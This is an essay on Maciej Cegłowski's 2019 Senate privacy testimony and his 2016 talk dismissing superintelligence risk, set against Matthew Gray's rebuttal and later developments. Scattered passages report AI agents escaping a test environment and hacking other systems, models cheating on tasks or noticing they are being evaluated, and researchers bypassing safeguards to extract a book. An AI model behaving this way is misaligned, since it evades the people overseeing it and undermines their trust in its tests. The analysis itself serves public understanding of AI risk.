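Cegłowski had long called machine learning "money laundering for bias", and Senator Sherrod Brown asked him to explain the phrase. In the Senate Banking Committee's transcript (2021), he describes a lender who wants to lend only to women in their thirties who have no children and will not have any. The law forbids choosing customers that way. The lender could instead train a program to pick out the same women from enough other data, without using any protected category. Nobody can find a rule by inspecting the program, so the lender appears to have done nothing wrong.

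Chase pointed out that investigators can compare the people a program accepts with the people it rejects without seeing inside it, as they often do when a human lender denies discriminating. Jones answered that this catches discrimination only after it has happened. It also depends on the government's willingness to bring such cases, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. Cegłowski believed that nobody yet knew what effects the systems were having, so he asked for outside researchers to have access to them.

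### Disagreement over the GDPR

Chase's prepared remarks, *Perspectives on the General Data Protection Regulation Of the European Union* (2019), described a law that depended less on consent. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and he said European regulators considered it in some ways the least useful. Whichever ground a company relies on, it may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. It also may not bundle requests, for example by requiring customers to let it use their data for something else in order to open a bank account.

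If Chase was right, the weather site made its 119 requests to get around the law. Cegłowski partly agreed, blaming the advertising networks for the pop-ups and writing that it was "not clear that this is the GDPR's fault". He also credited the law with making companies find and secure personal data they had lost track of. But he did not think better enforcement would be enough, because people would still depend on services they could not refuse. Chase thought it would take years to judge the law. In 2022 the Belgian regulator ruled that the advertising industry's standard consent system violated the GDPR, which supports Chase's reading. Cegłowski had predicted that the system would return in a modified form if regulators blocked it, and Europeans still see consent pop-ups constantly.

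Cegłowski also weakened his own argument when he answered Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, who had suggested requiring active consent only before companies collect sensitive data or share data outside the customer relationship. He wanted to require it for all data, since machine learning can reconstruct sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Chase disagreed, saying many uses of data are harmless and useful. Unless companies stopped collecting most data, Cegłowski's rule would produce many more of the consent requests he had just called disempowering.

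Both men worried about small companies. Cegłowski wrote that the GDPR had strengthened Google and Facebook at the expense of smaller advertising businesses. Chase cited a study that found a 17 percent drop in the number of European technology investments, relative to American ones, soon after the law took effect. Senator Robert Menendez later sent Cegłowski, himself a small-business owner, a written question about how small businesses could afford to comply. The committee printed "Response not received in time for publication" under this and every other written question to him.

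### What he asked Congress to do

At the end of the hearing, Brown asked him what Congress should do. Cegłowski first repeated his call for a time limit on behavioral data, with an exception for anything people chose to keep. Facebook should not delete their wedding pictures, he said, but nobody needs a record of what they searched for seven years ago. Google had just offered to delete users' location history after 3 or 18 months, which he took as proof that its business did not need permanent records. This was weak proof because the setting was optional and few people may have used it, but the evidence improved in June 2020, when Google made deletion after 18 months the default for new accounts.

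He also wanted people to be able to download everything a site holds about them, in a form they can understand. His written statement extends this right to data brokers, which trade in information about people they have never dealt with. People would be able to see and correct brokers' records, much as they already can with credit reports. Startups in health, finance and banking would have to follow the same rules as established companies, and could not use machine learning to get around them.

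His last proposal was to let companies make legally binding promises about privacy. A company can normally change its terms of service whenever it likes, so customers have little reason to believe those terms. Cegłowski wanted to be able to promise that Pinboard had no third-party tracking, and to face heavy fines if he lied, or prison for outright fraud. Small companies could not beat free services on price, but they could compete on privacy if customers had a reason to trust them. Binding promises would also show how many people are willing to pay for privacy, which neither he nor the big companies knew. They would do less for people who cannot afford to pay, or who have to use Facebook because their child's school does.

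As evidence that free sites could manage without tracking, he pointed out that The New York Times had stopped using advertising networks in Europe after the GDPR took effect, and its advertising revenue there rose. But the Times has a famous name and its own sales staff, so a small publisher could not count on the same result.

### Whether models remember and forget

In an addendum on machine learning, Cegłowski wrote that nobody can run a trained model backwards to recover its training data, or remove the effect of specific data from the model. The first claim was already wrong in 2019. Four years earlier, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart had recovered recognizable faces from a face-recognition model, using only the people's names and access to the model.

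Language models have since provided much stronger examples. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After the researchers got around its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Such cases are exceptional because models have limited capacity for exact copies. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, far too little to store a typical training set. Well-known texts that appear many times in the data are the easiest to recover, but models can also memorize private details.

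Cegłowski's mistake made the privacy problem look smaller than it is. He wrote that a company could conceivably throw away its training data once training was complete. If the model can repeat some of that data, then some of it remains after the company deletes the original files.

His claim about forgetting has held up better. A company can retrain a model without the unwanted records, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model so that it stops giving certain answers, but they often leave the information in place. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods and then compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to cut running costs. On average, the models retained 21 percent of what they were supposed to have forgotten, and this rose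 to 83 percent after compression.

Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the hearing, although Brown had told the witnesses that this was "something we can really do". The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. About twenty states have passed their own laws, and most let companies collect a person's ordinary data until the person objects.

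## Views on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Cegłowski gave his best-known talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers, on October 29, 2016, though his CV dates it to 2015. He was responding to *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. Cegłowski had mocked the fear of such machines in 2014. By 2016 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many Silicon Valley investors had come to share that fear, and he thought he had to take them seriously.

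Cegłowski (2016), in *Superintelligence*, opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, and trusted the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He then asks whether AI could start a runaway reaction of its own, and lists six premises that he says Bostrom needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
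2. The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and could move into a new design without years of relearning.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself, and would do so again and again.

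The last premise is recursive self-improvement. Together the six premises lead to a very capable machine, but to show that it would be dangerous, the argument also needs the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual illustration is a machine that runs a paper clip factory and turns everything, including people, into paper clips without hating anyone. Cegłowski's version is a robot that engineers build to tell jokes. It spends a weekend redesigning itself, and on Monday its first joke is so funny that the engineers die laughing. He told the audience that he wanted to "vaccinate" them against the argument.

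Matthew Gray wrote the most detailed reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Gray thought Cegłowski had laid out Bostrom's case well, but corrected his account of the sixth premise. Bostrom claims that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every intelligent machine would want it.

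Cegłowski attacked the case first from what he called the inside view, judging a claim by its arguments, and then from the outside view, judging it by what kind of claim it is and who holds it. He imagined strangers in robes at the door with a brilliant argument that a UFO is coming. They might win the argument, but someone taking the outside view would see that they are a cult.

### Intelligence and control

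Cegłowski complained that AI researchers use "intelligence" for reasoning, skill with language, predicting the future and designing AI. Without a definition, he said, nobody knows whether a machine could maximize it. He added that a much smarter mind might be useless, "crippled by existential despair". Gray replied that the argument does not depend on the word. People build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines with brains that evolved for different problems, so, Gray argued, some problem-solving abilities must be very general. Gray added that those abilities also help to win conflicts, and that a machine could have more of them.

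Researchers can now measure some aspects of intelligence without agreeing on a definition of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that the best model's time horizon was about an hour and that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks are mostly software, so Cegłowski could still be right that intelligence is several things. But at least one economically important part of it has improved quickly, with no sign of the despair.

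He also doubted that intelligence gives control over others. He argued that Stephen Hawking could study cats all his life and still not talk one into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would be just as helpless because it would "have to talk to people to get what it wants". Even a muscular Einstein, he said, would have to use force on the cat. He also cited the Australian soldiers who tried to wipe out the emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed.

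Gray answered that people are much easier to influence than cats, since they follow arguments, take jobs and give in to blackmail. With an internet connection, a program could trade shares, rent computers and hire someone to catch the cat. As for the emus, repeated contests favor the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. When the user thoughtpeddler (2026) posted the talk on Hacker News again in June 2026, a reader pointed out that cat owners regularly get their cats to the vet, and that a keeper can move a tiger by drugging its food. Another reader called this brute force, but people had to invent the drug.

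A better objection is that intelligence does not speed everything up, and a machine seeking power would still need factories, laboratories and time. Gray says little about how long that would take. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, faced the same question in *Dr. Mike Israetel returns to debate*. When he warned of a superintelligence with a thousand nuclear weapons, his guest, an exercise scientist, asked how it would get them.

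The picture of AI as a helpless program on a server, however, is out of date, because AI agents now run code and use websites themselves. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. Willison (2026) compiled a timeline of the company's accidental attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### What a machine would want

Cegłowski did not believe the orthogonality thesis. He expected complex minds to have complex motives, so he thought a paper clip maximizer would probably write poems about paper clips or argue about them online. He also mentioned a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around smoking and playing World of Warcraft.

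Gray's counterexample was a corporation, which can have the simple aim of raising its own value and pursue it in a very complicated way. Complex goals also need not be kind. A machine could turn out like the roommate, but developers earn money from systems that get more done, and programmers find it easier to specify "as much as possible" than "enough".

The two men were partly discussing different things. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while Cegłowski was guessing which are likely, so both could be right. The likely minds matter more to anyone worried about real systems, and later writers have concentrated on them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) begins her outline of the case with the claim that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and because training may produce them by accident.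 She then looks for weaknesses in the case. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, they used to assume a sudden takeoff and a machine whose values fit a mathematical function, but now try to make a broader case.

Cegłowski compared the feared AI to a genie that takes every wish literally. Current language models are not much like that, since they can discuss poetry and usually understand what a person means. They can also understand a request and then cheat on it, which neither Cegłowski nor Gray discussed. Shapira worries that a very capable system is always "one steering wheel turn away" from something its owner did not want, and that could be true of a system with complicated motives.

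Another of Cegłowski's objections, the "argument from Slavic pessimism", probably helps his opponents. He said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they will never write correct ethics into a machine that redesigns itself thousands of times, especially with only one chance. He cited Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where attackers had just used a design flaw to take tens of millions of dollars.

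If a powerful machine is coming and nobody can make it safe, people should worry more. Pessimism about safety is reassuring only if it also means engineers will fail to build the machine, but a machine can work without being safe, just as an insecure webcam still records video. Gray took the argument as advice that designers should avoid needing a perfect solution, for instance by giving machines limited tasks, keeping their side effects small and making sure people can correct them.

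Others now sound more like Cegłowski than Gray did. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not stop development. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, makes "We won't align the first ASIs" (artificial superintelligences) one of his three main claims. They share Cegłowski's low opinion of engineers' ability to get this right, but unlike him, they expect superintelligence to arrive.

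### Self-improvement without surgery

Cegłowski said in 2016 that AI was succeeding because companies trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. A trained network is opaque, and he saw no part of it that anyone could keep adjusting to make it better at improving itself. He compared the idea of such self-improvement to a surgeon trying to become the world's greatest by repeatedly operating on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery. He thought an AI would also need a long childhood, because it would have to learn from people at human speed.

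Gray replied that a program that finds a faster way to do its own calculations can install the change and restart. It can also learn from many people at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will see 100,000. By Gray's estimate, Britain's National Health Service sees that many in 3.6 hours, so one year of its records would hold about 50,000 years of medical experience.

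Gray supposed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played about as many training games as Lee. In fact, its developers generated 30 million games of self-play to train just one of its networks. AlphaGo therefore needed far more experience than a person, which fits Cegłowski's view of neural networks. But it got that experience in a fraction of the time a human career takes, which supports Gray's point about speed.

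Cegłowski described trained networks fairly well but wrongly assumed that self-improvement means altering one directly. An AI system can instead write code, prepare training data and run experiments for the next system. In November 2026 METR reported fast gains in the skills that AI research requires. Gray, who believed that self-improvement could feed on itself with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years", had written that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he gave up that belief. METR's 2025 estimate was a doubling time of seven months, or about 30 weeks, but the two are not quite comparable, since METR measures the length of tasks and does not separate the AI's contribution from that of human researchers and larger budgets.

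In 2016 Cegłowski said that the only way to make a network better was to retrain it. Retraining would be much slower than the joke robot's self-improvement, which took a weekend. A commenter in thoughtpeddler's thread also observed that a model told to train a hundred improved versions of itself would soon use up the available computing power. The need to retrain is still a good reason to doubt an overnight takeoff, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that takes a few years.

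He also objected that intelligence belongs to whole civilizations. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. Gray suggested thinking of a server farm as several villages of Einsteins that share what they learn with one another. Language models are not really isolated in the way the stranded designers are, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But they run on chips from factories that people operate, and a machine that destroyed those people too early would soon be unable to replace its hardware.

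Cegłowski compared the study of the mind in 2016 to seventeenth-century alchemy. Alchemists were diligent experimenters, but they lacked the precise instruments needed to find the laws they were looking for, and mercury both misled and poisoned them. He took this as a reason to be humble about superintelligence. Engineers have since built systems that write software and converse fluently, still without an accepted theory of the mind, so the lack of understanding offers less protection than he implied. The alchemists' poisoning also suggests that experimenting without understanding can be dangerous.

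### Judging the believers

Cegłowski thought that belief in superintelligent AI looked like a religion from the outside. Believers expected an all-powerful being, either kind or the devil, insisted that everyone act immediately, and "of course, they need money!" He counted four promises of immortality, including brain scanning and backups kept by whoever runs the simulation we supposedly live in. He later argued that plans to land people on Mars also rested on faith.

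He also disliked the argument that even a tiny chance of saving trillions of future beings outweighs problems like malaria or war. He said that people under communism had heard the same excuse, that everything was broken because fixing the world had to come first.

Cegłowski's harshest charge was that Silicon Valley's AI believers were engaged in "AI cosplay". Bostrom had listed the skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, and Cegłowski thought the believers were working through the list themselves. His favorite example was Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator. Cegłowski also said the industry had turned surveillance into a powerful system of social control and left it to people "distracted by a crazy idea".

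On Boing Boing, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow praised the talk and added that stories about AI let the rich present inequality as natural and even beneficial. Weird Things' *how to tame your superintelligent robot…* (2017) was also sympathetic, but its author had been making the same arguments since 2008 and found nothing new in them.

None of this shows that the believers are wrong, since they could be vain, greedy and strange whether or not the machine will be built. Gray pointed out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that only their arguments and results tell them apart. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost.

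The outside view is still useful to someone who cannot judge the arguments. Cegłowski borrowed this point from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man was convinced by one crackpot history after another until he noticed that they contradicted each other. Someone with that experience has good reason to distrust feeling convinced, but distrusting an argument that AI is dangerous is not evidence that AI is safe.

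To outsiders, the people worried about AI now look less like a fringe group. In 2017, Gray could already name Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and other prominent researchers among them. MIRI recounts that members of the US Senate have since held a forum on "doomsday scenarios" and that the UN secretary-general has acknowledged the researchers' alarm.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a newer criticism of the believers in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He says they spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence existed, and that after the release of ChatGPT many began to treat it as something on its way. This is more useful than a complaint about their manners because it identifies a gap in their argument, which is why we should expect superintelligence to arrive. Measurements like METR's fill some of that gap, though a trend in software tasks does not show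 what happens beyond human ability.

Gray and Cegłowski also disagreed, without either offering evidence, about whether the fear distracts people from surveillance and misuse. Gray thought attention to one danger probably helps with related ones.

### Ten years later

In a 2016 talk, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, a summary from June 2026, leaves out the last four words, which makes a remark about the technology of 2016 look like a permanent verdict. Gray agreed in 2017 that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem". But some experiments were already possible in 2016. Four months before the talk, Amodei, Olah and colleagues had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed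 problems that researchers could study in existing systems.

By 2026 such experiments are routine. The security startup Gray Swan, for instance, measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Researchers can check whether existing systems do what users want.

Researchers cannot yet test a machine much smarter than themselves. The written reasoning of some models now includes remarks that they are probably being evaluated, so good behavior in those tests proves less than it seems to.

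Cegłowski's emphasis on data has held up reasonably well. The progress of the following decade came from large networks trained on enormous collections of text, not from an elegant self-improving algorithm. But he underestimated computing power and better training methods. Developers also train models on material that other models write, and on tasks where a program can check the answer, so progress depends less on watching people than he expected.

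He was more clearly right about power. Altman now runs OpenAI. Cegłowski had said that people who expect a machine to take over the world use that belief as a reason to get there first. A commenter in the 2026 thread makes nearly the same complaint, that AI executives warn of what is coming while "doing their best to accelerate it". Cost has also narrowed the field, since only a few companies can afford to build the newest models. According to figures in that thread, training a model like GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026, but a leading model probably costs billions.

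But a few companies could control AI and then lose control of it. Cegłowski ended by comparing his opponents to atomic scientists who thought only about the risk of igniting the atmosphere and forgot that they were making nuclear weapons. The real scientists had to deal with both dangers, and they calculated the risk to the atmosphere before the test. Another reader of the talk pointed out that nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

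### Looking for work on AI

In November 2026 Cegłowski's CV opened with a request for work on the "social and civilizational consequences of AI", including research, writing and policy. He wants to join an organization that recognizes "the transformative nature of the technology" but is uneasy about "the cramped terms of the current debate", though he does not say whose terms he means.

Cegłowski's use of the word "transformative" is not a retraction, because he had already called machine intelligence "world-changing" in Zagreb and said it would affect the world "in profound ways". He still lists the talk among his highlights, but the description there mentions only hard takeoff, though the talk covered more. In 2016 he had also rejected the orthogonality thesis and mocked the whole culture of AI alarm, and the CV does not show whether he still would.

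Cegłowski programs with AI himself, and writes that his years with Perl, a language famous for being hard to read, prepared him well for "muttering inscrutable incantations at an AI". His writing in 2026 has mostly been about space, although he promised in *new martian writing* (2026) to keep writing at Idle Words "on all sorts of topics".
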